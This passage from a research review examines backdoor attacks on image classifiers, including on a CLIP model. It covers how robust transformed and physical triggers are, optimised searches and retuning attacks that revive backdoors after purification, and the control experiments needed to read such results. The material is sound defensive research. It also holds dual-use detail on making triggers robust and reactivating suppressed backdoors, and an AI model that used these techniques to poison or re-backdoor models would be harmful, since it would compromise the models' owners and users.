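The trigger can be much fainter in the training images than at test time and still work. When the Hello Kitty cartoon was blended into 577 training images at an opacity of 0.02, the trigger worked on 92.96% of faces at an opacity of 0.1 and 99.89% at 0.2.

Sometimes a network learns so little from a faint trigger that strengthening the trigger at test time doesn't help. Chen and colleagues blended glasses into training faces at 20% opacity and tested them at full opacity. With 57 poisoned images, the attack success rate was above 90% for medium-sized purple sunglasses but 7.25% for large black-framed glasses. With 577 images, it passed 90% for every pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

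A stronger trigger also helped only if it had the right pattern. When Chen and colleagues put other sunglasses or reading glasses on the test faces, the ASR was 0%, even without the confidence requirement. This makes it unlikely that just any opaque pair of glasses would have triggered the backdoor. But their networks chose among 1,283 people, so a misclassified face had little chance of being labeled as the target by coincidence. That is much more likely in a network with ten classes.

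### Transformed triggers in face recognition

Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, tested a wider set of changes on a published face-recognition network that distinguishes 2,622 people. Its trigger is a square pattern that the attackers had derived from the network by optimisation. Pasquini and Böhme blended it into photographs at a strength of 0.7, and the unaltered trigger worked on 89% of them. They made each change to the trigger before adding it, so the rest of the photograph stayed the same.

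For most changes, the ASR fell steadily as the change grew. Shrinking the trigger lowered the ASR much more than enlarging it. Covering the trigger's centre or upper-left part lowered the ASR more than covering the same number of pixels elsewhere. Sharpening or softening the trigger had almost no effect. Increasing its contrast, increasing its opacity, and moving it towards the middle of the picture each raised the ASR above its starting value, so a network doesn't always respond most strongly to the version of the trigger used in training.

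This backdoor was more robust than the one in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Changes too slight to see never reduced the ASR below 50%. One plausible reason is the trigger's size, since a large square that moves slightly still covers most of its old position, while a 3 × 3 patch does not. The two attacks also used different methods to choose the trigger and train the network, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

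Pasquini and Böhme repeated the test on a network that estimates a person's age group, with a different trigger and the youngest group as the target. The ASR was just under 85% with the original trigger and never fell below 40%, even when they covered the trigger completely. Before the attack, the network was correct only about 55% of the time, and after poisoning, nearly all its mistakes were predictions of the target class. So on this network, a transformed trigger with an ASR of 45% would be hardly better than no trigger.

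Objects that are not altered copies of the original trigger can also activate a backdoor. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a search for such objects in a collection of common face accessories. Some of the objects it found differed from the attacker's trigger, and the attacker had inadvertently made them work as triggers too. Chen and colleagues found no such objects among the glasses they tried, so not every backdoor has unintended triggers. When a backdoor does have them, a defender who reconstructs one trigger and trains the network against it may leave others working.

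### Triggers in front of a camera

When a trigger is photographed, distance changes its size, angle changes its shape, and lighting changes its colours, whether or not the attacker intends it. A Post-it note fooled the traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues, which shows that a physical trigger can work, but one photograph is little evidence of how reliably it works.

Li and colleagues printed some triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The network trained with a fixed patch classified every picture correctly, and the one trained with a varied patch gave the target class every time. Li and colleagues also photographed pictures unlike anything in CIFAR-10 with the patch on them, and got the same result. These tests were small and the papers report no success rates, but the results agree with the digital experiments.

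Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, once wearing real sunglasses and once wearing real reading glasses. They found that digitally edited training images were not enough, so the attacker also had to add real photographs. To test the attack on each friend, they trained on the 20 photographs of the other four, plus edited images. With the sunglasses and 20 edited images, the attack succeeded on all five photographs of two of the friends. For the others, some photographs still failed when the total reached 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses were less reliable, although at least one angle worked for every person once there were 80 poisoned images. The attack succeeded on some photographs that showed little more than the side of the glasses.

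Pasquini and Böhme made a more controlled comparison by asking eight volunteers to hold a printed copy of the square trigger in front of a webcam. A frame on the screen showed where to hold it, so each photograph had a digital counterpart with the trigger at the same position, size and angle. The printed and digital triggers had similar success rates, but the network was usually less confident about the printed ones. This suggests that digital tests are a reasonable guide to physical ones, at least for this network and for changes that can be reproduced digitally.

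An attacker can also design a physical object to serve as the trigger. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in an attack on robot-control models, described in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. They first adjusted the texture, position and size of a three-dimensional trigger while keeping the model's weights fixed, then trained the backdoor into the model.

### Transformed triggers on purified models

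None of these experiments tested a transformed trigger on a purified network. Li and colleagues treated their backdoored networks with Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse to compare those defenses with ShrinkPad, but they reported the treated networks' attack success rate only for the original trigger.

Min and colleagues were not studying transformed triggers, but they tested their Blended backdoor at an opacity of 0.2, twice the 0.1 used in training. After treatment with the five practical methods, its ASR was at most 5.77% at 5% poisoning and at most 5.20% at 10% poisoning, compared with 0.90% for the never-backdoored control.

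The ASR of these purified networks thus stayed low even with the trigger at twice its training opacity. In the face-recognition experiment with 1,154 images, the same doubling raised the ASR of an intact backdoor from 44.90% to 95.63%. The purified networks' result is evidence against assuming that a stronger trigger will always reactivate a suppressed backdoor.

This evidence is limited, though. Min and colleagues did not report the ASR at 0.1 opacity, so we cannot tell whether the stronger trigger worked better than the training version. They tested one pattern in one position and no opacity above 0.2. They also chose ANP's pruning cut-off partly by this ASR, which favours a good result at 0.2 and provides little evidence about 0.3.

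The highest figure, 5.77% for I-BAU, exceeds the roughly 0.7% expected from evenly spread errors, given that network's clean accuracy of 93.47%. The rest may be a remnant of the backdoor, or a general tendency to predict the target class when noise is present. Raising the opacity to 0.3 or 0.4 on this network and on a control would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The transformation most likely to reveal a remnant of the backdoor probably depends on the purification method. A method that trains only on clean images has no information about the trigger's position. If it only weakens the network's response to the trigger, moving the trigger should weaken that response further, so increasing the trigger's opacity or contrast is the better test. Exact purification and trigger reconstruction correct the network only for the trigger as the defender placed it, so a shifted copy might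 still work, provided it worked before purification. Both predictions are based on how the methods work and still need testing.

### A sweep with controls

Such a test needs at least three networks of the same design: the backdoored network, its purified version, and a never-backdoored control. The backdoored network shows which transformed triggers worked before purification. Without it, a researcher might credit purification for the failure of a patch that never worked in that position. The control shows how often the same picture fools a network that has no backdoor. Purifying a second control is also sensible, since purification usually lowers accuracy and so adds ordinary mistakes.

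For a 3 × 3 patch on CIFAR-10, the sweep could cover all 900 positions, then sizes from 2 × 2 to 8 × 8, then opacities from half the training value up to 1. Changing one property at a time shows which ones matter, and the researcher can then test a smaller set of combinations. With 9,000 test images outside the target class, the 900 positions require 8.1 million classifications per network, which is manageable for networks this small. The researcher should transform the trigger before adding it to the image, as Pasquini and Böhme did, because transforming the whole image also changes its content and may add borders.

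Each setting then gives three success rates, which have to be read together:

| Backdoored | Purified | Never-backdoored | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Purification stopped this version of the trigger |
| High | High | Low | Part of the backdoor survives |
| Low | Low | Low | This version never worked, so it gives no information about purification |
| Low | High | Low | Purification changed which triggers work, or introduced a new weakness |
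| High | High | High | The picture fools networks of this kind without a backdoor |

The last row becomes more likely as opacity rises. If two images have brightness 0.2 and 0.9 at the same pixel, and the trigger has brightness 0.5 there, blending at an opacity of 0.8 gives 0.44 and 0.58, which shrinks the difference from 0.7 to 0.14. At an opacity of 1, a full-image trigger replaces every test image with the same picture, so the network outputs the same class each time and the ASR is either 0% or 100%. In a ten-class network without a backdoor, that class could easily be the target. Chen and colleagues report that their poisoned networks always output the target class when given the trigger pattern alone, but this would be weak evidence of a backdoor without their other tests.

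Even a fainter overlay can mislead a clean network, either by hiding the object or by adding features of the target class. A pale blue tint might make pictures look more like airplanes against the sky. The strong noise in the experiment by Li and colleagues reduced accuracy on clean images to 36.4%. If a trigger did the same to a never-backdoored network and the mistakes were spread evenly, the network would assign about 7% of images to the target class, compared with less than 1% at normal accuracy. Mistakes on distorted images may also cluster in a few classes, and the figure would be much higher if the target were one of them. The researcher should therefore also record how many triggered images the network still classifies correctly.

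Two easy extra measurements help to interpret a high ASR. The first is the share of untriggered images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class, which would have exposed the problem with the age-recognition network. The second is the ASR of an unrelated pattern with the same size and opacity, such as the other pairs of glasses that Chen and colleagues tried. If the unrelated pattern works as well as the trigger, the network is reacting to the disturbance rather than to what the attacker trained it to recognize.

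A sweep over thousands of settings can also produce a high ASR by chance. Suppose the best setting for the purified network gives an ASR of 12% on that network and 2% on the control. The fair comparison is with the control's own best setting, which might reach 10%. The researcher can choose each network's best setting on half the test images, measure the ASR on the other half, and repeat the comparison with several controls trained from different random starting weights.

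## Searching for an altered trigger that works on a purified model

An attacker chooses a transformed trigger in advance, but finds an optimised trigger by running a search that uses a model's responses to choose a small perturbation to add to the original pattern. Such searches reactivate the backdoor in purified models far more often than simply making the trigger more opaque does.

Their success is also harder to interpret. The search may strengthen what remains of the backdoor, or it may only find an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which could fool a clean network just as well.

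### One perturbation for every image

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) is the main study of optimised triggers on purified models. Zhu and Wu had helped to design FT-SAM, one of the defences the study attacks. The team had noticed that purified networks still processed triggered images internally much as the backdoored networks did, and asked whether a slightly different trigger would restore the backdoor behaviour.

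Their method looks for one perturbation, Δ, that the attacker can add to every triggered image. Written in terms of probabilities, it solves

min over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ of the sum of [ −log pₜ(x′ + Δ) − λ log(1 − max over k ≠ t of pₖ(x′ + Δ)) ]

The sum runs over images x′ that carry the original trigger. Here pₖ is the probability that the purified network assigns to class k, t is the target class, ρ limits the size of the perturbation, and λ, which Zhu and colleagues set to 1, is the weight of the second term.

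The first term falls as the target class becomes more probable, and the second falls as its strongest competitor becomes less probable. Suppose the network gives a triggered image of a frog a probability of 0.6 for "frog", 0.3 for the target and 0.1 for a third class. The loss is 1.20 + 0.92 = 2.12. If a perturbation changes these probabilities to 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, the loss falls to 1.20 + 0.43 = 1.63, even though the target's probability is unchanged. The search can therefore make progress by lowering the correct class's probability first.

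In the main experiments, Δ could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. The search used 1,000 triggered images, and the researchers measured the ASR on test images that the search had not used.

How the attacker finds Δ depends on their access to the purified network:

- **Weights visible.** The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the loss, changes Δ slightly to reduce it, trims Δ back to the permitted size, and repeats.
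- **Queries only.** The attacker submits images and reads the network's output probabilities. The search alters a random square of Δ and keeps the alteration if the loss falls. It allows up to 10,000 queries per image, or ten million for 1,000 images, which the network's operator might notice. In a test on Blended, though, using fewer images made little difference to the ASR.
- **Transfer.** The attacker purifies networks at home with several known methods, finds one Δ that works on all of them, and uses it on the real target.

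Transfer is easiest for an attacker who supplied the backdoored network, because they have a copy to purify. An attacker who only poisoned images in someone else's dataset would first have to train a similar network, and a perturbation found on that network might transfer less well.

### Success rates on CIFAR-10

Zhu and colleagues tested seven attacks, including BadNets, Blended, SSBA and WaNet, on PreAct-ResNet18 with a 10% poisoning rate. They purified each network with six methods, using clean images equal to 5% of the training data. The table shows the average ASR (%) over the seven attacks. This average was 98.26% before purification.

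| Purification method | Original trigger | Optimised, weights visible | Optimised, queries only | Optimised, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18 | 97.62 | 71.64 | 99.16 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 | 99.51 |
| I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 | 85.18 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 | no reliable figure |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 | 80.55 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 | 70.33 |

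The last four methods had reduced the average ASR to below 7%. When the attacker could see the weights, the search raised the average to between 84.77% and 96.49%. The ASR exceeded 85% in 27 of the 28 combinations of these methods with the seven attacks. It reached only 21.78% for I-BAU against Input-Aware, an attack whose trigger differs from image to image.

The results for Neural Cleanse provide little evidence about reactivation, because it had left four of the seven backdoors working exactly as well as before, and there was no suppressed behaviour to restore in those four.

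Searches that relied on queries were less effective and sometimes made the trigger worse. On networks purified by Neural Attention Distillation, the Blended attack's success rate fell from 47.64% with the original trigger to 14.14% after the search. The algorithm starts from an initial perturbation and accepts only changes that improve on it, so it may never return to the unaltered trigger. A real attacker would keep whichever trigger worked better.

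For the transfer tests, the researchers split the six methods into two groups of three and used each group to attack the other. They limited the size of Δ, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, to 1. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, each value can change by about 0.018, but the search can also concentrate the change in a few pixels.

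Transfer worked well on average, but its success varied by attack. On FST, the ASR was 98.69% for WaNet and 24.07% for Blended. The preprint's transfer results for FT-SAM match its visible-weight results for I-BAU to two decimal places on all seven attacks, which is almost certainly a copying error.

### The same search on networks without a backdoor

The main objection to these results is that the search also succeeds on models that were never backdoored. In a control in the same study, Zhu and colleagues ran the search with visible weights on clean CIFAR-10 models and reached an ASR of 85.00%. The original triggers work on only about 1% of images in such a network, judging by the never-backdoored control of Min and colleagues, so nearly all of the 85% must come from the added perturbation. An increase from a few per cent to 90% on a purified network is therefore not in itself evidence of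 a surviving backdoor.

The study repeated the comparison on other datasets and with a second network design, VGG-19. The table gives the ASR (%) on clean and purified networks, averaged over attacks and purification methods, and the difference in percentage points.

| Network and dataset | Clean, weights visible | Purified, weights visible | Difference | Clean, queries only | Purified, queries only | Difference |
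|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 8.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 | 2.95 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 16.35 | 43.60 | 51.04 | 7.44 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33 | 67.14 | 13.81 | 50.87 | 61.81 | 10.94 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 31.28 | 14.02 | 40.81 | 26.79 |

If purified networks are as easy to fool by ordinary means as clean ones, the difference between their attack success rates estimates how much a surviving backdoor contributes. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and visible weights, that difference is 8.92 of 93.92 percentage points, or less than a tenth of the successes. On Tiny ImageNet, it is 31.28 of 71.04 points, or 44%.

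Even the small CIFAR-10 difference is somewhat inflated, because the purified average includes Neural Cleanse and Neural Attention Distillation, which had left several backdoors working. For the other four methods, the average is 92.18% with visible weights, only 7.2 points above the clean models, and 58.47% with queries, only 1.5 points above.

The results also vary by purification method. When the attacker can see the weights, I-BAU matches the clean models and FST is 11.5 points above them. When the attacker uses queries, FT-SAM is 18.1 points above the clean models, FST is 1.7 points below and SAU is 13.8 points below. SAU trains the network against adversarial perturbations, which probably explains why its networks resist the query search better than clean models do.

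Subtracting the clean network's success rate can also understate the role of the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the search already succeeds on 85% of images in a clean network, so even a fully intact backdoor could add only 15 points. The observed difference of 8.92 points is 59% of that maximum. On Tiny ImageNet, the clean network's rate is 39.76%, and the difference of 31.28 points is 52% of the possible increase. The two datasets look similar by this measure, and the smaller difference on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect how often the search succeeds without a backdoor.

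However, purified networks may be easier to fool for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. For example, fine-tuning on a few thousand images might make a network more fragile in general. Applying the same purification to a network that never had a backdoor would show how much of the difference this explains.

Zhu and colleagues take the higher attack success rates on purified networks as evidence that these networks are specifically vulnerable. The Tiny ImageNet results support this fairly well, since query attacks succeeded almost three times as often on the purified networks, but the CIFAR-10 query results barely support it.

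Tiny ImageNet may separate the networks better because pushing images into one particular class is probably harder with 200 classes than with ten. For clean ResNet-18 models with visible weights, the ASR was 85.00% with ten classes, 53.33% with 43 (GTSRB) and 39.76% with 200 (Tiny ImageNet). The datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of classes is only a plausible explanation.

With a large enough limit on the perturbation, Zhu and colleagues reached an ASR of nearly 100% against every purification method, but at that point the original trigger may hardly matter. Plotting the ASR on purified and clean networks for a range of limits would be more informative. If part of the backdoor survives, the purified networks should start to give the target class at smaller perturbations than the clean ones.

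### Backdoored CLIP models

The same study also tests CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class, without training on those classes. Zhu and colleagues poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image–caption pairs so that triggered pictures would match "banana", then tested the model on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They searched for perturbations using the image–caption task because they assumed an attacker would not know how the victim planned to use the model.

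They tried two defences: ordinary fine-tuning on clean image-text pairs, and CleanCLIP, which also trains on the images and the texts separately. The ASRs below are percentages averaged over four attacks. The average was 92.57% before either defence.

| Defence | Original trigger | Optimised, weights visible | Optimised, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 56.84 | 92.08 | 91.71 |
| CleanCLIP | 26.84 | 80.46 | 70.19 |

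Neither defence had removed the backdoors by the usual standard. Even after CleanCLIP, the original trigger still worked on 17% to 50% of images, depending on the attack. The search therefore strengthened triggers that still partly worked, which is less surprising than reviving triggers that had stopped working.

The comparison with clean models covers only the image classifiers, so it is unclear how often the same search would make an unpoisoned CLIP model answer "banana". The rate might be low because there are 1,000 classes to choose from, but we can't judge the size of the effect without measuring that rate.

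### From a change in weights to a change in pixels

In a 2024 study, Min and colleagues first retrained a purified network briefly on a few poisoned images, which restored its backdoor. They then looked for changes to the input that would make the purified network behave like the retrained one. They call this the query-based reactivation attack.

A small neural network, the generator, produces a separate perturbation for each image. Training adjusts the generator's weights, θ, to solve

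min over θ of average [ S(f(Wᵣ; x), f(Wₚ; x + ε·φ(θ; x))) + α·ℓ(f(Wₑ; x + ε·φ(θ; x)), y) ]

Here φ is the generator, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and ε scales them so that no pixel value changes by more than 16 of the 255 brightness steps. Wᵣ, Wₚ and Wₑ are the weights of the retrained, purified and exactly purified networks. S measures the difference between two sets of classifier outputs, ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, y is the correct label and α weights the second term. The average covers 500 clean and 500 triggered images.

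For example, if a picture of a frog has the trigger patch, the retrained network classifies it as an airplane, the target class, but the purified network classifies it as a frog. The first term trains the generator to alter the picture so that the purified network also classifies it as an airplane. Without the patch, both networks classify the picture as a frog, so the generator learns not to change the classification.

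When Min and colleagues used only the first term, the perturbations also fooled a clean network. To prevent this, they added the second term, which penalises the generator whenever the perturbed image fools the exactly purified network. They used that network in place of a clean one because an attacker might not have a clean one.

With both terms, the attack raised the average ASR on purified CIFAR-10 networks by 66.13 points, from about 2% with the original triggers to roughly 68% with the perturbed ones. The perturbations rarely produced the target class on purified networks without the trigger, or on clean networks with or without it.

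Min and colleagues conclude that these are not typical adversarial perturbations and that they accurately represent the weight changes needed to reactivate the backdoor. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the low success rates on the controls are partly a result of the training objective. Its second term selects perturbations that do not work on the exactly purified network, which behaves much like a clean one, and the clean images in the training set train the generator to do nothing when there is no trigger.

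The generator also receives the whole picture, including the trigger, so it could itself learn to recognise the patch and add an ordinary adversarial perturbation only when the patch is there. That would give a high ASR on triggered images and a low one on clean images even if the purified network had lost its backdoor. The penalty makes this harder, but training can often find perturbations that fool one network but not another.

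A suitable control would repeat the attack on a network that was never backdoored. The researcher would teach a copy of this network the backdoor, using as many poisoned images as needed, then train a generator, with the same penalty, to make the original network behave like the copy. If the ASR also rose by about 66 points, the result on the purified model would be no evidence of a surviving backdoor, but if it rose much less, that result would be strong evidence of one.

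The attack's transfer between purification methods gives some support to Min and colleagues' interpretation. When they trained the generator against one method and used it on networks purified by the others, the average ASR was 32.1%. The exactly purified network came from the same backdoored network, so the penalty should have discouraged perturbations that exploit weaknesses shared by all networks derived from it. The perturbations that transfer may therefore exploit something that practical purification leaves behind and exact purification removes. But exact purification also trains a network on triggered images, which could make it harder to fool on such images for other reasons.

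Despite its name, preparing the attack requires the purified network's weights as well as queries, because someone has to retrain a copy of that network. An attacker without the weights would have to purify a network of their own and rely on the altered trigger transferring to the target, which worked about half as often.

### A retest on traffic signs

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer purification method, IMS, against the query-only attack of Zhu and colleagues. IMS searches for parts of the network whose removal stops suspected backdoor behaviour without harming ordinary classification. It checks this selection by also applying the opposite pruning, which should preserve the backdoor and damage ordinary classification.

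The experiments used traffic signs from GTSRB, five attacks and two network designs, PreAct-ResNet18 and MobileNetV3-Large. Each purification method received 100 clean images per class. The attacker could make unlimited queries and compute a separate perturbation for each image, which allows more freedom than using a single perturbation for all images.

Over the ten combinations, the average ASR after the search was 60.4% for IMS, 61.1% for FT-SAM and 40.3% for SAU. According to the paper's text, the ASR for IMS was below 50% in half the cases, but its table shows this in four of the ten. Dunnett and colleagues acknowledge that IMS does not improve resistance to reactivation.

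Individual results vary widely around the averages. For SSBA on ResNet, the ASR was 98.19% with IMS, 84.34% with FT-SAM and 70.68% with SAU. For BadNets with SAU and unlimited queries, the ASR was only 0.41% on ResNet but 44.07% on MobileNet.

This retest did not include a control model that had never been backdoored. The nearest available comparison is the 50.87% that Zhu and colleagues measured on clean ResNet-18 models trained on GTSRB. The retest's averages on ResNet alone were 62.9% for IMS and 62.1% for FT-SAM, which are 11 to 12 points above that figure, and 39.9% for SAU, which is 11 points below it. The comparison is rough because the attack and the training data differ.

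Dunnett and colleagues also measured how often the networks still recognised the altered signs correctly. On average, their accuracy on these signs was 31% of their clean accuracy before purification with IMS, 35% with FT-SAM and 33% with SAU. The search thus disrupted all three about equally, but the SAU networks chose the target class less often. A network with an ASR of 40% can therefore misclassify a much larger share of the altered signs.

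### Alternative triggers in poisoned classifiers

A purified network might also respond to a pattern that looks nothing like the original trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* that someone who has never seen the trigger can find such patterns in poisoned networks. They did not purify the networks, but they compared poisoned networks with clean ones and found a much clearer difference than in the searches described above.

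The method first makes the classifier less sensitive to fine pixel changes by adding random noise to many copies of an image, cleaning each copy with a denoising network, classifying it, and taking the most common answer. It then searches for large perturbations that change this answer. For poisoned networks, the resulting pictures often contain blotches of colour related to the trigger. A person selects a blotch, either crops it out or makes a plain 30-by-30-pixel patch of the same colour, and pastes the result onto other images.

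Sun and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet pictures, with three attacks and either two or five classes. In every case, the reported alternative trigger worked better than the original. For a five-class BadNets network, the ASR was 89.20% with the new patch and 72.60% with the attacker's original trigger. Random crops from the same perturbed pictures reached only 11.02%, so it mattered which part of the picture was used. But the test sets held only 50 or 200 images, and the 89.20% is the result for the best of several patches.

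The method also worked when the trigger had no distinctive colours. A network that distinguished pandas from airplanes had a black-and-white trigger, which blends in with a panda's colours. The perturbed pictures showed no obvious blotches, but two noisy crops from them worked on 88.60% and 83.00% of images, compared with 75.80% for the original trigger.

To check that the method did not depend on their own expertise, the researchers asked 15 people with basic knowledge of machine learning to examine classifiers from TrojAI, a public collection of clean and poisoned networks. The five who used the full method were right 89% of the time about whether a classifier was poisoned. Their patches worked on 97% of images in poisoned classifiers and 6% in clean ones.

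The gap between 97% and 6% is far larger than the gap between 93.92% and 85.00% that Zhu and colleagues found for purified and clean CIFAR-10 networks. The networks and datasets differ, and an intact backdoor should be easier to detect than a suppressed one, but the type of search probably matters too. A perturbation tuned across the whole image can exploit weaknesses that almost any network has, while a patch taken from a few pictures has to work on other pictures without further tuning.

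This patch method is therefore worth trying on purified networks. If patches from a purified network produced the target class on, say, 60% of images, while patches made the same way from a purified clean network did so on 6%, a surviving backdoor would be the most likely explanation. A failure would be less informative, since a weakened backdoor might not produce visible blotches. The method also works only for patch triggers, so it could not detect the remains of a full-image blend or a warp.

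## Relearning the backdoor from a few poisoned images

A search for an altered trigger can succeed by exploiting weaknesses that almost any network has. Relearning avoids this problem because it keeps the original trigger and instead briefly trains the purified network on a few poisoned images. A high ASR afterwards cannot come from an added perturbation, although the network could still have learned the backdoor from scratch.

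### The retuning attack

The main experiment of this kind is the retuning attack in Min and colleagues' 2024 study. They fine-tuned each purified CIFAR-10 network for five passes through 1,000 images. Almost all of these were clean training images with correct labels, which keep clean accuracy from falling. The rest carried the original trigger and the target label: five images for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for label-consistent poisoning.

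Retuning used far fewer poisoned images than the original attack. A BadNets network in this experiment had already seen 2,500 poisoned images in each of 100 passes, or 250,000 presentations, and retuning added 25 more.

The table shows the ASR (%) after retuning for ResNet-18 networks with 5% poisoning. The last two columns show the averages across the four attacks before and after retuning, calculated from the published figures.

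| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| ANP | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| I-BAU | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| FST | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 | 0.7 | 93.9 |
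| BTI-DBF | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 | 1.5 | 92.1 |

With five poisoned images, the BadNets trigger again worked on every test image, whichever of the five practical methods had purified the network. A single image poisoned with the Blended trigger restored an ASR between 54.9% and 100%, while the ASR of the two controls barely changed.

The ASR straight after purification did not predict the ASR after retuning. FST had the lowest average of any method straight after purification, half that of exact purification. After retuning, its average was 93.9%, compared with 2.2% for exact purification.

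An owner who monitored only clean accuracy would not notice the change. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points in the networks purified by practical methods, and it rose every time in those purified by I-BAU.

Min and colleagues repeated the test with poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, with two larger networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161), and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The ASR after retuning was above 50% in 96 of the 111 combinations of practical method, attack and setting, including those in the table. It was at most 8.12% in the never-backdoored and exactly purified networks.

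Some of the exceptions are large. On ResNet-50, the BadNets trigger worked on only 17.94% of images after I-BAU and retuning, compared with 100% on ResNet-18. FT-SAM kept the ASR of label-consistent poisoning to 17.96% on ResNet-50 and 12.23% on DenseNet-161. The ResNet-50 control's ASR rose further on BadNets (to 4.10%) than the ResNet-18 control's, so the larger networks were not simply slower to learn from a few poisoned images.

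In one case the backdoor did not return. When only 1% of the training images had carried the Blended trigger, the attack success rate of a network purified by ANP rose from 0.29% to 0.82%, below the control's 2.77%.

### Savings, and how the dose changes them

The idea that fast relearning is evidence of retained structure is older than neural networks. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and timed how long he took to learn them again. He usually needed less time than at first, and he treated the time saved as a measure of what he had retained.

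For a network, the comparison has to be with another network that never learned the material. In 2025, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, stated the criterion for classifiers that are supposed to have forgotten some of their training images. After relearning, such a network should do no better on the forgotten images than a network trained from scratch without them and then given the same relearning. The equivalent for backdoors is

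savings(n) = ASR of the purified network − ASR of the control, after retuning both with n poisoned images

The result depends heavily on n, the number of poisoned images, which is why Min and colleagues used five BadNets images rather than ten. They give no figure for ten. The first two rows of the table below are their results for FST. The other two are invented to show what more images might do.

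| Retuning | FST network (%) | Control (%) | Savings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.2 |
| 5 BadNets images | 100 | 0.20 | 99.8 |
| 10 images (invented) | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 images (invented) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The purified network is the same in every row, but its savings rise from almost none to almost total and fall back again as the number of poisoned images changes. A researcher who used 50 images would conclude that purification had left the network as if it had never had a backdoor. The test is informative only when there are enough poisoned images for the purified network to relearn the backdoor but too few for the control to learn it.

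The window also depends on the training settings. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Min and colleagues used 25 BadNets, 10 Blended or 35 SSBA images, with a learning rate a tenth as high. The ASR of the controls stayed below 3%.

Savings in percentage points can also exaggerate a small head start. The control's ASR was 0.2% with five BadNets images and would apparently have been much higher with ten, so it must climb steeply somewhere between the two. In that range, a network that needs just one image fewer than the control could have a far higher ASR at the same dose.

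Counting the poisoned images each network needs before its ASR passes, say, 50% avoids this. The count resembles time to relearn, an existing measure of forgetting that counts the training steps a network needs to recover what it was supposed to have forgotten. The published BadNets results are consistent with the purified network needing one image and the control ten, a saving of 90%, but also with their needing five and six, a saving of 17%.

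Assuming that more poisoned images never lower the ASR, the published doses set a minimum for how many fewer images the purified networks need than the control. With Blended, every purified ResNet-18 network in the first table passed 50% ASR after one image and the control did not. The control therefore needs at least two images, so the purified networks need at least 50% fewer. The same reasoning gives at least 33% fewer for label-consistent poisoning, 17% for BadNets and 9% for SSBA. By this measure, the Blended results are the strongest evidence, although the BadNets results look more dramatic.

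But results from a single image are noisy. Min and colleagues retuned the never-backdoored network for Blended twice, once alongside the networks with 5% poisoning and once alongside those with 1%. The poisoning rate should not affect a network that was never poisoned, yet its ASR, averaged over three runs, was 8.12% the first time and 2.77% the second. With only one image, the choice of image may matter a good deal.

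The remedy is to test a range of doses, with several random choices of images at each. One retuning run uses 5,000 image presentations, compared with five million for training the original network. Testing ten doses with three repeats on both networks would therefore take about 6% of the compute used for one training run.

### What else could make a network learn quickly

Faster relearning is evidence that a purified network retained the backdoor only if the network doesn't learn faster in general. It might, because a network fine-tuned on a few thousand images may fit its data less firmly than one trained on 50,000, so a handful of odd examples might change its behaviour more easily. The never-backdoored control in these experiments had not been purified, so comparing against it cannot rule this out.

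The exact-purification network partly answers the objection, since it came from the same backdoored original and had also been fine-tuned on a small set. But a tenth of its tuning images had carried the trigger with their correct labels, so retuning had to reverse recent, explicit training on the trigger with as few as one to ten images. We'd expect a low ASR in that situation whether the earlier training had erased the backdoor or only outweighed it.

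Two further controls would separate these possibilities. The first is to purify a network that never had a backdoor and then retune it with the same doses. The second is to retune the purified network with a trigger it has never seen, such as a patch of another colour in another corner. If five images of the new patch also produced an ASR near 100%, the network would be easy to poison in general, and the old trigger's fast return would not be special.

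Even specific savings don't show what the network has kept. A BadNets backdoor requires the network to detect the patch and then connect that detection to the target class. Purification might cut the connection but leave the detector. The network would then relearn the backdoor much faster than a clean network, which has to learn both parts, even though no link between the trigger and the target survived. Retuning with the old trigger and a new target class would test this. If the network learns the new target as quickly as the old one, it probably kept only the detector. If it learns the old target faster, part of the connection survived as well.

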